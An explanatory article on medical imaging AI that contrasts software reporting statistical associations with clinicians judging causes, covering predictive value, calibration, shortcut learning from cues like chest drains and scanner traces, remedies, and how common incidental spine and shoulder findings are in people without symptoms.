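# Medical imaging AI that reports associations while clinicians judge causes: how the work is divided and what goes wrong

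## Scans, readers and software: the background

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses x-rays, CT and MRI scans and other pictures of the inside of the body, usually to point out places that look diseased. In most hospitals it works alongside a reader, the person who interprets the scan, who is usually a radiologist (a physician trained to read images). The software's output measures resemblance, so a high score for pneumonia means that the image looks like the images labelled "pneumonia" that the developers used to build the program. A person still has to judge whether the patient has pneumonia and whether it is causing her cough.

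An association is a statistical link between image features and a label, and it can hold without either one causing the other. A finding is anything visible on a scan, whether or not it matters to the patient. A causal judgement is a decision about what caused a finding, or whether the finding causes the patient's symptoms. An MRI scan of a painful back can show a bulging disc that has nothing to do with the pain, so a reader who spots the bulge still has to decide whether it causes the pain. Most research on imaging software tests only whether readers spot findings.

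### From a cough to a treatment

Suppose a sixty-year-old woman has coughed for three weeks and now has a fever. Her family doctor requests a chest x-ray and briefly explains why on the request. In its guidance on imaging reports, the American College of Radiology (ACR) advises doctors to include a specific question as well, because this helps the radiology department choose the right scan and makes the report more relevant to the patient.

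A radiographer takes the picture: positions her, sets the exposure, asks her to hold her breath, and checks that the image is good enough to read. American hospitals call this person a radiologic technologist, and the ACR holds that interpreting images, even provisionally, lies outside the technologist's role. (Practice varies. In Britain some radiographers with extra training do write reports.)

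The radiologist then looks at the image and sees an opacity low on the right side, a pale patch where the lung should look dark. Such a patch can come from pus in the air spaces, fluid, blood, a collapsed piece of lung or a tumour. The radiologist describes the patch and its location, lists what it may represent and signs the report, which becomes the official interpretation.

The treating clinician, here the family doctor, can gather information that the radiologist didn't have. She can ask about weight loss and smoking, listen to the chest, and send blood for a white cell count, though a high count has many causes. Fever, crackles over the same part of the lung and a high count together make infection the most likely source of the patch, so she prescribes antibiotics. She may also order a second x-ray some weeks later. If the patch has gone, infection was a good explanation, but if it's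 still there, something else may be causing it, perhaps a tumour blocking an airway, and the patient goes for a CT scan.

### "Correlate clinically"

Radiologists often end a report of this kind with "correlate clinically" or "clinical correlation is recommended". They are asking the treating clinician to consider the finding alongside the history, the examination and the other tests before acting on it.

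Many clinicians can't stand being told to "correlate clinically" in a radiology report, since they know that this is their job. A radiologist writing on The Health Care Blog (2016) recalls using the phrase three times in a row in one report as a trainee, after which a supervisor asked how he would like it if clinicians wrote "correlate with images" on their requests. A columnist in Diagnostic Imaging concedes that some colleagues use the phrase like a nervous tic, but offers a fair defence. Clinicians routinely send scans with hardly any background on the patient, and a reader who doesn't know the history can't correlate the findings with it.

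The better complaint about "clinically correlate" is that it often doesn't tell the clinician what to check. Health Imaging describes a 47-year-old woman with a 3 cm mass in the tail of the pancreas, which the radiologist reports as either a pseudocyst (a walled-off pocket of fluid) or a cancer, adding only "clinically correlate". The magazine argues that the radiologist should specify what to correlate, and that the bare phrase won't protect anyone in court after a poor reading. Past pancreatitis, for instance, would make a pseudocyst more likely, so the radiologist could have asked the clinician to check the patient's history for it.

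Radiologists also judge causes. *How to Read Your Radiology Report*, a guide for patients, includes a sample report on a CT scan for abdominal pain. Its first line states that nothing on the scan accounts for the pain, which is a causal judgement. The next describes a new 2 cm spot in the liver that can't be identified from the scan. The radiologist then draws on the patient's history to recommend an MRI scan, because the patient once had breast cancer, which might have spread. How much radiologists leave to the clinician varies between reports. *Correlation of the Strength of Recommendations for Additional Imaging to Adherence Rate* drew on all 29,138 outpatient chest x-ray examinations at one academic hospital in 2008 and sorted the radiologists' recommendations for a follow-up CT scan into absolute ones and ones that depended on the ordering clinician's judgement.

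Handing a question from one person to another carries risk even when no software is involved. Radiology Today describes a 55-year-old man with discomfort in the upper abdomen whose x-ray study showed an irregular lining low in the oesophagus. The radiologist judged this compatible with inflammation from acid reflux and recommended another look after treatment. The patient did not return to his physician for 14 months, and a biopsy then found cancer. The suggested cause was wrong or incomplete, and the check that might have exposed the mistake came too late.

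### What the software computes and how researchers score it

An image classifier is a program that scores how strongly an image resembles the training images for each label on a fixed list. Its developers adjust the program's internal settings over many labelled images until its outputs match the labels well, rather than writing rules for what pneumonia looks like.

The program estimates P(Y | X), the probability of the label Y given the image X, in the notation of *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020). A recent commercial example is DeepHealth's chest x-ray software, which detects suspected abnormalities and marks where they are, according to Imaging Technology News (*FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). Such a program should mark the pale patch on the coughing woman's x-ray. Other products measure organs, draft reports or move urgent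 scans up the reader's queue.

Researchers score readers and programs with the same few measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears.
- A false positive is a flag on someone who does not have the disease.
- A false negative is an all-clear for someone who does.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the disease.

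Positive predictive value matters most to the person looking at a flag, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. Writing p for the share of tested people who have it:

$$PPV = \frac{sensitivity \times p}{sensitivity \times p + (1 - specificity) \times (1 - p)}$$

Suppose a program detects pneumonia on x-rays with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1,000 people are scanned (the numbers are invented). If 200 of them have pneumonia, the program flags 180 of those and 80 of the 800 people without it, so about 69% of its flags are right. If only 20 have pneumonia, it flags 18 of those and 98 of the other 980, so about 16% of its flags are right. The program is the same in both cases, but a reader who accepted every flag in a clinic where the disease is this rare would be wrong about five times out of six.

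Two readers' sensitivities do not show whether they miss the same patients. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, described to Knowable Magazine a hypothetical program that finds 95% of the lung nodules on CT scans while radiologists find 90%. He expects the radiologists to catch some of the 5% that the program misses, because people and programs fail in different ways. If he is right, a radiologist working with the program could do better than either alone, provided that the radiologist knows when to overrule it.

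All these measures need a reference standard, the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score a reader or a program. It may be a biopsy result or the verdict of a panel of experts. If the panel only looked at the same x-rays and voted on whether each shows an opacity, a program with 95% sensitivity flagged 95% of the x-rays that the panel judged to show one, but the score doesn't measure whether it can identify the cause.

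### How many devices there are

*The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), of which 1,230 (76%) are in radiology and 154 are in cardiology, the next largest category. The count comes from the FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the agency last updated on 4 September 2026, according to its log of device news, *CDRH New* (2026).

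Mesko compiled his total himself, but it is close to other counts. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, analysed 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025, and AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* gives their radiology figure as 1,094. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, adds 135 radiology devices for the first half of 2026, which brings the sum to 1,229, one fewer than Mesko's total. Across all specialties, Golshani and Joseph found that authorisations rose from an average of 1.8 a year between 1995 and 2014 to 264 a year between 2023 and 2025.

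These numbers count the products companies may sell in the United States. They don't measure how many hospitals have switched a given product on or how often readers look at its output. The radiology total also includes products that flag no disease, such as a tool for planning procedures on blood vessels. The FDA compiles the list by searching public summaries for AI terms and, as IntuitionLabs notes, warns that it is not comprehensive. The FDA's log for 16 September 2026 includes a notice on exempting some radiology detection, diagnosis and triage software from premarket notification, the route by which nearly all of these devices reached the market. Exempt products would have no new authorisation to count, so the list may become less complete.

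### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, and the coughing woman can supply an example of each.

Association describes how often things occur together, such as what proportion of patients with a particular kind of patch on their x-rays have pneumonia. Anyone with enough records can find this proportion by counting. It has the form P(Y | X), as does the classifier's output.

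Intervention concerns what happens if somebody acts, such as how many more patients like her would recover if doctors gave them antibiotics. Pearl writes this as P(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that someone sets X from outside. Old records can mislead here because doctors tend to give antibiotics to sicker patients, which may make the drug look useless or harmful. A randomised trial avoids this problem by using chance to decide who receives the drug.

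A counterfactual concerns what would have happened to a particular patient had things been different. If a patient takes antibiotics and her cough goes away, the counterfactual question is whether it would have gone away without them. Nobody can rerun her illness to find out, so an answer has to come from an understanding of how such illnesses develop, together with what did happen to her. Whether a patch on a scan explains a patient's cough is also a counterfactual question, because it depends on whether she would still be coughing if whatever caused the patch were absent.

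Castro and colleagues give an example of a variable that predicts an outcome without causing it. Sunlight damages skin cells and also raises vitamin D, so a person's vitamin D level predicts skin damage, but taking vitamin D pills does not affect the damage. Under their test, one thing directly causes another if forcing the first to different values, with all else held constant, changes the likelihood of the second. Vitamin D fails this test. A program could therefore predict skin damage fairly well from vitamin D levels but be useless as a guide to preventing it.

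Pneumonia produces the patch on an x-ray, so a program that predicts pneumonia from the image is predicting a cause from its effect. Castro and colleagues call this an anticausal task. The program still learns only an association, P(Y | X), the probability of the label given the image. It can therefore use anything in the image that is associated with the label, including shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease.

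In a common account based on Pearl's levels, software reports associations and clinicians reason about interventions and counterfactuals. Knowable Magazine comes close to this view when it says that radiologists' understanding of disease lets them interpret images in ways that AI cannot. Langlotz tells the magazine that, with the older computer alerts about drug interactions, he takes the machine's advice and weighs it against everything else he knows about the patient.

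It is plausible that software reports associations while clinicians judge causes, but this is a claim about how people behave and needs testing. Experienced radiologists recognise a great deal at a glance, which looks more like association than causal reasoning. The software's training labels can also contain clinical judgement. Developers often take them from old radiology reports, and Castro and colleagues point out that the radiologist's conclusions may have drawn on blood tests and other results as well as the image. The program then learns to match those conclusions from the image alone.

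The software's output usually goes to the radiologist, who often knows little about the patient, while the treating clinician, who does know the patient, may see only the finished report. The account also assumes that clinicians form their own judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when one's own reading or other evidence should have prevailed, and it could lead clinicians to use the software's resemblance score in place of a causal judgement.

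## What the software reports, and how its associations mislead

The software receives the coughing woman's x-ray as a grid of brightness values and converts it into a number between 0 and 1 for each disease on its list. How much a clinician should trust a high number depends on how common the disease is among the clinician's patients and on which features of the image raised the number. Nearly all the research on this question compares the software's output with labels that record whether a disease is present, so it covers detection but not the judgement of causes.

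### From old scans to a flag

Developers can train a program on a public collection such as NIH-CXR14, released with the US National Institutes of Health, which holds 112,120 chest x-rays from 30,805 patients. Language software extracted its 14 disease labels from the radiologists' reports. Collections of this size contain mistakes. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a plain grey image in NIH-CXR14. They also found a skull x-ray labelled with lung diseases in PadChest, a Spanish collection of 160,861 chest x-rays.

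During training, the program scores an image, and the training procedure turns the gap between score and label into a penalty. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the correct label:

$$\text{penalty} = -\log P(\text{correct label} \mid \text{image})$$

If the label is "pneumonia", a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. The procedure then slightly adjusts the program's internal settings to lower the penalty, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. The penalty depends only on the score and the label, so a program that bases its scores on the lung receives the same penalty as one that bases them on a tube lying across the chest, provided both produce the same scores.

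With enough images, the settings that minimise the average penalty give a score close to P(Y | X), or more precisely, to the share of similar images that carried the label *in the training data*. A program is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 80% of the images it scores at 0.8 show the disease. Programs are often poorly calibrated. Pedersen and colleagues tested one set of image features on three tasks and found overconfident scores on all three.

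In the last step, the software flags every image that scores above a cut-off, which the manufacturer usually picks. A reader who sees only the flag can't tell whether the score was just above the cut-off or close to 1.

### How many flags are right

As the pneumonia example showed, a smaller share of a program's flags are correct when the disease's prevalence (the share of patients who have it) is lower. At 1% prevalence, a program with the same 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity that reads scans from 10,000 patients produces 90 true flags and 990 false ones, so 8.3% of its flags are correct. At 10% prevalence, it produces 900 of each, so half are correct.

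A stricter threshold produces fewer false flags but misses more patients. Suppose raising it lifts specificity to 99% and lowers sensitivity to 70% (these numbers are also invented). Among 10,000 patients at 1% prevalence, the program then produces 70 true flags and 99 false ones, so 41% of its flags are correct, but it misses 30 patients with the disease instead of 10. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm, which the score doesn't measure.

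Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUROC of 1 means the program ranks the images perfectly, 0.5 means it does no better than chance, and below 0.5 means it tends to rank images without the disease above images with it.

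AUROC measures only the order of the scores. A program can rank images well even when every score is far too high, which is roughly what Pedersen and colleagues found. AUROC also doesn't depend on prevalence, so eleven out of twelve flags in a clinic can be wrong even when the AUROC is high.

### Taking the program to another hospital

As a quick test of which way causation runs between an image and its label, Castro and colleagues ask whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. Editing a picture of skin would not have changed a biopsy result, because the pathologist examined tissue, so a program that predicts biopsy-proven melanoma from such pictures is predicting a cause from its effect. Editing the picture might well have changed a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", because the dermatologist reached it by looking at the picture.

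The direction matters when the program moves to a place with different patients. If the disease causes the image, and only the frequency of the disease changes, then Bayes' rule gives the correction. The disease looks the same as before, so the evidence in the image keeps its weight and only the starting odds move:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{odds of disease in the new clinic}}{\text{odds of disease in the training data}}$$

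Suppose half the patients in the training data were ill, and the program scores an image at 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a clinic where 1% of patients are ill, the odds of disease are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are nine times that, or 9 to 99, and the corrected score is 8.3%. At 10% prevalence, the corrected score is 50%. These scores match the shares of correct flags above because a flag from a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity also multiplies the odds by nine. The correction needs a calibrated score and a decent estimate of the disease's prevalence in the new clinic.

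Other changes are harder to correct for. The disease may look different in the new patients, or the new hospital's staff may label the same image differently. Castro and colleagues see no way to correct for either without strong assumptions about what changed. For the labels, they suggest recalibrating them or redoing some of the labelling. In theory, differences in age, sex or ethnicity matter less in tasks where the label comes from the image itself, such as outlining a tumour, because the rule that links image and outline still holds for the new patients. The training images must still have covered people like them.

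A change of scanner can affect any of these tasks. Engineers usually try to compensate by aligning the images and standardising their brightness, or by training the program to produce the same internal description whichever scanner took the image. Castro and colleagues warn that this training can fail, or even do harm, if the frequency of the disease changed along with the scanner.

One worked example combines a change of scanner with a change of patients. A team trains a program on prostate scans from a research project with a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI machine and mostly young volunteers, then uses it in ordinary clinics with 1.5-tesla machines and older patients. Because both the image quality and the prostates differ between the two settings, the program may wrongly learn that image quality predicts the risk of cancer.

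The way patients are selected for a dataset can also make its associations misleading. Doctors biopsy only skin lesions that look suspicious, so a dataset labeled by biopsy leaves out most of the harmless moles that a program would have to assess in practice.

### The chest drain

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, the chest drain, to let the air out, and the tube is visible on later x-rays. So the collapse reaches the image by two routes:

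$$\text{image} \leftarrow \text{edge of the lung} \leftarrow \text{collapsed lung} \rightarrow \text{drain} \rightarrow \text{image}$$

A model trained to detect pneumothorax can lower its training penalty by recognising either the collapsed lung or the drain used to treat it. In the NIH-CXR14 test images that Pedersen and colleagues used, nearly two-thirds of the x-rays labelled as pneumothorax (1,692 of 2,665) show a drain. A drain is good evidence that a doctor has already found the collapsed lung, in which case software isn't needed to find it.

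Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Oakden-Rayner and co-workers trained a standard network on NIH-CXR14 and measured its performance separately on images with and without chest drains. The AUROC was 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without. An AUROC of 0.770 means that the program ranks a healthy patient above one with a collapsed lung in almost a quarter of such pairs. The images without drains include those of patients who have not been treated yet.

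The size of the collapse may explain some of that gap. A large collapse is easier to see on an x-ray and also more likely to be treated with a drain, so a program that looked only at the lung might still do somewhat better on patients with drains. But size alone probably doesn't explain a drop from 0.94 to 0.77, and other groups have found the same pattern in a second large collection of chest x-rays and in six newer models that learned from images paired with text.

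Other equipment can mislead the software in the same way. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, mention programs for atelectasis (a collapsed or airless part of a lung) that used heart monitor cables as a cue.

### Emergency rooms, archives and refried beans

The best-known case about hospitals dates from 2018, when Zech and colleagues studied a program that looked for pneumonia in x-rays from several centres. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, describe what they found. The program had learned to recognise the signature of a machine in an emergency room, where pneumonia was much more common. A plausible diagram for this is a chain:

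$$\text{pneumonia} \rightarrow \text{visit to the emergency room} \rightarrow \text{that room's machine} \rightarrow \text{signature in the image}$$

Within those hospitals, a program that used the signature predicted better than one that didn't. At another clinic the signature is missing, so the program loses that advantage.

The COVID-19 programs of 2020 had a worse problem. Researchers were in a hurry and had few x-rays of infected patients, so many of them took their positive images from one archive and their negative images from another. Everything that differed between the archives then predicted the label:

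$$\text{COVID-19 label} \leftarrow \text{source archive} \rightarrow \text{traces in the image}$$

Here the researchers created the link between disease and cue when they assembled the collection, so the disease need not have caused the cue, directly or indirectly. DeGrave and colleagues, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such programs, modeled on the published ones, and found that shortcuts accounted for most of their performance. They call the mixing of archives nearly the worst case of confounding, but they also found shortcut learning in more carefully collected data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later study of COVID-19 collections, notes that networks can tell x-rays from different hospitals apart and that very few of the pandemic's many models did well in real clinical tests.

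Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, deliberately took this to an absurd conclusion. They used the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large collection of knee x-rays from patients who had also answered questions about their diet. According to Dartmouth Health, they trained programs to predict from an x-ray whether a patient abstained from refried beans or from beer, and the predictions were surprisingly accurate. ZME Science gives the accuracy as 63% for beans and 73% for beer. Those figures are unreliable evidence of how well the programs worked, because press reports use "accuracy" loosely for several measures, and even a true accuracy rate means little without the share of patients who abstain. If 73% of the patients avoided beer, a program could be right 73% of the time by predicting that everyone did.

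One plausible guess is that the association between knee x-rays and eating beans comes from geography, because people in different places eat differently and also go to different clinics, whose machines leave different traces in the images. Brandon Hill, a co-author, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) that people want to assume the software sees what a human would see with better vision. The knee study is a useful test of that assumption because nobody thinks that beans leave a mark on the knee, so the software must be using something else. Predicting pneumonia from a chest x-ray makes medical sense, so if a program relied on the same kind of traces there, people could mistake its accuracy for an ability to detect the disease.

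### Cues that no reader can see

A radiologist can see a drain on an x-ray, as well as heart-monitor cables, the "R" that marks the patient's right side, and the hospital's name in the corner. A radiologist who knows that a program relies on drains can look at a flagged x-ray, notice the drain and discount the flag. Experiments are needed to find out whether radiologists actually notice such things.

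Readers can't always detect errors caused by a shortcut, even when the shortcut relies on something visible in the image, such as a chest drain. When the program misses a collapsed lung because there is no drain, the screen shows an ordinary x-ray with no flag and no sign of the reason. The reader must already know about the weakness or find the collapse unaided.

Many shortcuts are invisible. An emergency room's machine, for example, may leave a faint pattern of noise across the whole image, and a radiologist looking at the x-ray cannot recognize that noise as typical of a machine used on many fracture patients. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for detecting shortcuts, cites a case in which the scanner's identity perfectly predicted the hip fracture labels.

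Brain MRI has the same problem with the patient's sex. Neural networks can tell men's brain scans from women's, and clinicians generally can't do so reliably. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, used this to build a shortcut deliberately. They trained a program to recognise Alzheimer's disease on scans from 174 healthy women and 140 men with Alzheimer's, but only 4 healthy men and 2 women with the disease. A program could do well on such data by working out the patient's sex. In this case the researchers' selection created the association:

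$$\text{Alzheimer's disease} \rightarrow \text{selected for training} \leftarrow \text{sex} \rightarrow \text{image}$$

Sex and disease both affect who gets into the collection, so inside the collection they go together, even if they are unrelated outside it.

To find out which parts of the image the program relied on, the team trained two more programs, one to predict Alzheimer's from a much more balanced set of patients and one to predict sex. For each program, they ranked the 95 brain regions in a standard atlas by influence on the output. The suspect program's ranking resembled the sex predictor's in ways that the balanced program couldn't account for, with a correlation of 0.89. On chest x-rays, where the team built a similar link between sex and fluid around the lung, the correlation was about 0.9 for one common type of network and about 0.8 for another. It fell towards zero as they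 added more patients who broke the pattern.

They also found that a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the internal features of the balanced chest x-ray program almost as well as from those of the skewed one (AUROC of 0.909 against 0.924). Yet the balanced program did much better on patients who did not fit the pattern. So recovering sex or hospital from a program's internal features does not show that the program uses that information for diagnosis.

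### Splitting the test set

The standard way to expose a shortcut is to record whether a suspected cue is present in each test image, then measure the program separately on each combination of disease and cue. With drains, the four groups are patients with both a collapsed lung and a drain, only a collapsed lung, only a drain, or neither. Achara and colleagues report accuracy in the group where the program does worst. A program that relies on the cue will do badly on patients who have the disease or the cue but not both, and an average can hide this when such patients are rare.

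Whether testing reveals a misleading association depends on how the test set is put together. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained programs to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, on chest x-rays chosen so that 95% showed either men with fluid or women without it. An ordinary program had an AUROC of 79% on the original test set and the same on a test set with no link between sex and fluid. The problem appeared only when they reversed the link, so that 95% of the test images came from the combinations that were rare in training. The AUROC then fell to 46%, slightly worse than chance.

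Testing at an outside hospital, the more familiar safeguard, catches a program that relies on a cue found in only one place. It can miss a program that relies on chest drains, since hospitals everywhere use them. DeGrave and colleagues warn that external testing alone may be insufficient because the old and new data can contain the same shortcut.

Another test is to cover parts of the image and see whether the program still works. If it can diagnose a lung disease with the lungs blacked out, it is relying on something other than the lung tissue. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study, did this with several kinds of medical image and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest x-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors can look for in photographs of the back of the eye, it found no sign of a shortcut in the performance figures, although other analyses raised doubts. The study also notes that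 a program can focus on the right region but use the wrong feature within it.

For all of these tests, someone first has to suspect a particular feature, such as a drain. Someone then has to go through thousands of images to record which ones contain it.

### What tests of newer models found

The drain, emergency-room and COVID-19 cases mostly involved networks trained on labelled images from one or a few collections. Many newer systems start with a large pre-trained model, which has learned general features from an enormous number of images, sometimes together with the text of reports. *SHORTKIT-ML* raises the concern that a shortcut in a pre-trained model can spread to every task that developers build on it, though one might hope that broader training would reduce reliance on shortcuts.

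Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a model pre-trained on chest x-rays and medical text. They left its image-reading part unchanged and attached 17 simple classifiers to it, one at each stage of processing, to see when its predictions became confident. For pneumothorax on NIH-CXR14, the final AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a far smaller gap than the older network's.

It is unclear whether this result shows progress. Another program labelled the pneumothorax-free images for drains, and when the researchers checked five images by eye, three that were labelled as having no drain did have one. Also, if each AUROC compares only images within its own group, every image in the first group has a drain, so the drain can't help to tell the sick from the healthy there, and a program that relied on drains could still pass the test. Pedersen and colleagues base their conclusion on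 the confidence curves. Confidence diverged between the groups only in the late stages of processing, as we would expect from earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts if the cue were confined to one spot. They call these signs of shortcut learning, which seems about right.

Their figures for PadChest are more informative, although they give them less emphasis. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.875 over all the test images, but 0.801 on images from Philips machines and 0.852 on images from the other make. The overall figure can be higher than both of the others when the make of the machine predicts the disease, as it did here. Of the 82 test images with a pneumothorax, 78 came from Philips machines, while the images without one were split about evenly between the two makes. Some of the program's apparent skill may therefore have come from recognizing the make of the machine. The exact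 numbers deserve little weight, because only four images with a pneumothorax came from the second make.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a newer kind of network, the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and uses components called attention heads to determine how much weight each patch gets. One of the network's 144 heads concentrated on writing in the top left corner in 123 of 200 chest x-rays. When they painted over the corner with matching texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in those images and hardly changed in the others. Two other transformers had a similar head. After they retrained the whole network on x-rays, 121 of the 123 images still triggered the behaviour.

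When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched the head off in a working diagnostic program, only 10 of the 200 diagnoses changed, and changes were no more likely for images with the corner effect than for images without it. Switching off three suspicious heads changed 20 diagnoses, again with no difference between the groups. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network must store the corner text redundantly in other places, and that tests of output can't detect the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the network attends to the text but the diagnosis doesn't depend on it. The head was already there after training on everyday photographs, before training on x-ray labels could have reinforced it, so it may just respond to sharp contrast. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. As with sex in Achara and colleagues' programs, finding the cue inside the network is easier than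 showing that diagnoses depend on it.

### How well the remedies work

Developers can do a good deal about a shortcut if they know what it is and have labels for it. Müller and Berens compared several remedies on the fluid-around-the-lung task, where the ordinary program had fallen to 46%.

The simplest remedy is rebalancing: show the program the rare combinations (women with fluid, men without) more often during training, so that sex stops predicting the label. Adversarial training adds a second classifier that tries to recover the patient's sex from the program's internal features, and penalises the program whenever it succeeds. A third family divides the internal features into two parts, one for the disease and one for sex, and adds a penalty for any statistical dependence between them:

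$$\text{total penalty} = \text{prediction errors} + \lambda \times \text{dependence between the two parts}$$

The number λ sets how much weight the separation gets. Two of the better ways to measure the dependence are distance correlation and an estimate of mutual information. Both are zero only when the two parts are independent.

| Remedy | AUROC, sex unrelated to disease | AUROC, link reversed | Sex recovered from the disease features |
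|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 46% | 85% |
| Adversarial training | 83% | 64% | 69% |
| Rebalancing | 88% | 84% | 67% |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 88% | 85% | 54% |
| Mutual information | 88% | 85% | 52% |

The last column, also from Müller and Berens, gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that guesses the patient's sex, where 50% is chance. Rebalancing alone did nearly as well at diagnosis as the more elaborate methods, even though it left a fair amount of information about sex in the features. Distance correlation without rebalancing hardly helped (49% with the link reversed). On retinal scans with an artificial shortcut, combining the two methods raised the AUROC with the link reversed from 74% to 98%, while rebalancing alone raised it to 90%.

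These numbers are encouraging, but Müller and Berens tested an easy version of the problem, with one known shortcut and a reliable label for it on every image. Boland and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for hospitals, where many possible cues interact and every institution records different things about its scans. Their remedy needs less labelling. They train a "teacher" network on a small set of images that someone has carefully picked to be free of the shortcut, then train a "student" on the large flawed collection, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions at each stage of processing. In many of their tests, the student performed nearly as well as a program trained on clean data. However, someone still has to assemble the clean set, and it is not obvious how anyone would check that it is free of a cue they can't see.

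Achara and colleagues tried to correct for a shortcut after the program had been trained. They located the image regions behind the shortcut and reduced the influence of those regions when the program ran, and accuracy improved in the group where it had been lowest. The method is better suited to a cue that stays in one place than to one spread over the whole image.

None of these techniques can determine whether a given cue should be removed. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, compare two programs. The first predicts biopsy results from pictures of skin, using a collection in which racial groups had unequal access to dermatology clinics, so cancer appears more or less common in some groups than it really is. The second predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, using a collection in which the disease is more common among older patients. In both, a personal characteristic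 predicts the disease, and the statistics have the same structure. But removing information about race would improve the first program, while removing information about age would make the second worse, because age really does raise the risk of Alzheimer's.

Jones and colleagues describe a third case, in which removing the traces of each region's scanner may not work at all. If doctors in one region send patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease than doctors in another, the disease itself looks different in the two sets of images, and the scanner traces are mixed with real signs of illness. The researchers doubt that any general method can separate the two without better data. A developer cannot tell from the images and labels alone which case applies, because that depends on how the patients came to be scanned.

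## From a finding to its cause: what clinical judgement adds

Even if a program uses no shortcuts and marks only discs that really bulge, its marks don't show whether a bulging disc is causing a patient's back pain.

When an AI flags a finding, a clinician still has to judge whether it is real, what produced it, and whether it explains the symptoms. A reader can often tell from the image, perhaps with a second scan, whether the finding is real. A bulge might come from decades of wear or a fall last month, and the patient's history helps more than the image in working out which. Knowing the cause still doesn't establish whether the bulge explains the pain, since a bulge from a bad fall can be painless and one from ordinary wear can hurt. Most of the evidence on whether findings explain symptoms comes from studies of spines and joints that involved no AI.

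### Worn discs in people without pain

Brinjikji, Luetmer and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic Literature Review of Imaging Features of Spinal Degeneration in Asymptomatic Populations*, pooled 33 studies of 3,110 people who had no history of back pain. They estimated how common each finding is at each age:

| Finding in people without back pain | Age 20 | Age 40 | Age 60 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
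| Disc degeneration (general wear) | 37% | 68% | 88% | 96% |
| Disc bulge | 30% | 50% | 69% | 84% |
| Disc protrusion (one part of the disc pushes out) | 29% | 33% | 38% | 43% |
| Annular fissure (a split in the disc's outer ring) | 19% | 22% | 25% | 29% |
| Facet degeneration (worn joints behind the discs) | 4% | 18% | 50% | 83% |
| Spondylolisthesis (one vertebra slips over another) | 3% | 8% | 23% | 50% |

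A program that detected disc bulges perfectly would mark half of pain-free forty-year-olds. Brinjikji and colleagues conclude that many of these changes are probably part of normal ageing. But many of the people studied were volunteers, and the estimates don't separate mild changes from severe ones, so people in pain may have more severe forms of the same changes.

A finding can be common in healthy people and still cause pain in some of the people who have it, so the table doesn't prove that discs don't matter. In *MRI Findings of Disc Degeneration*, Brinjikji, Diehn and colleagues (2015) compared adults aged 50 and younger with and without back pain, and found degenerative changes more often in those with pain.

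Some imaging findings are much rarer than others in people without back pain. *Back pain was less explained than leg pain*, a study of back-pain patients with and without nerve-root trouble, cites a review of 45 papers. In that review, 54% of people without back pain had disc degeneration and 27% had a herniated disc, but only 2–5% had a displaced or compressed nerve root. A compressed root is therefore harder to dismiss as incidental. In the review's pooled results, the odds of back pain were 2.3 to 3.6 times as high in people with degenerative changes as in people without them, depending on the change. The study calls these associations weak.

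Shoulders are a more extreme case. The review *Rotator cuff imaging abnormalities in asymptomatic shoulders* found that earlier studies reported rates from 0% to 100%, and it rated the evidence as low or very low in certainty. Ibounig, Järvinen and colleagues (2026), in *Incidental Rotator Cuff Abnormalities on Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, improved on these studies by inviting a random sample from a national health survey in Finland. They scanned both shoulders of 602 people aged 41 to 76 and found abnormalities of the rotator cuff, the tendons that hold the joint together, in 96% of shoulders without symptoms and 98% of shoulders with them.

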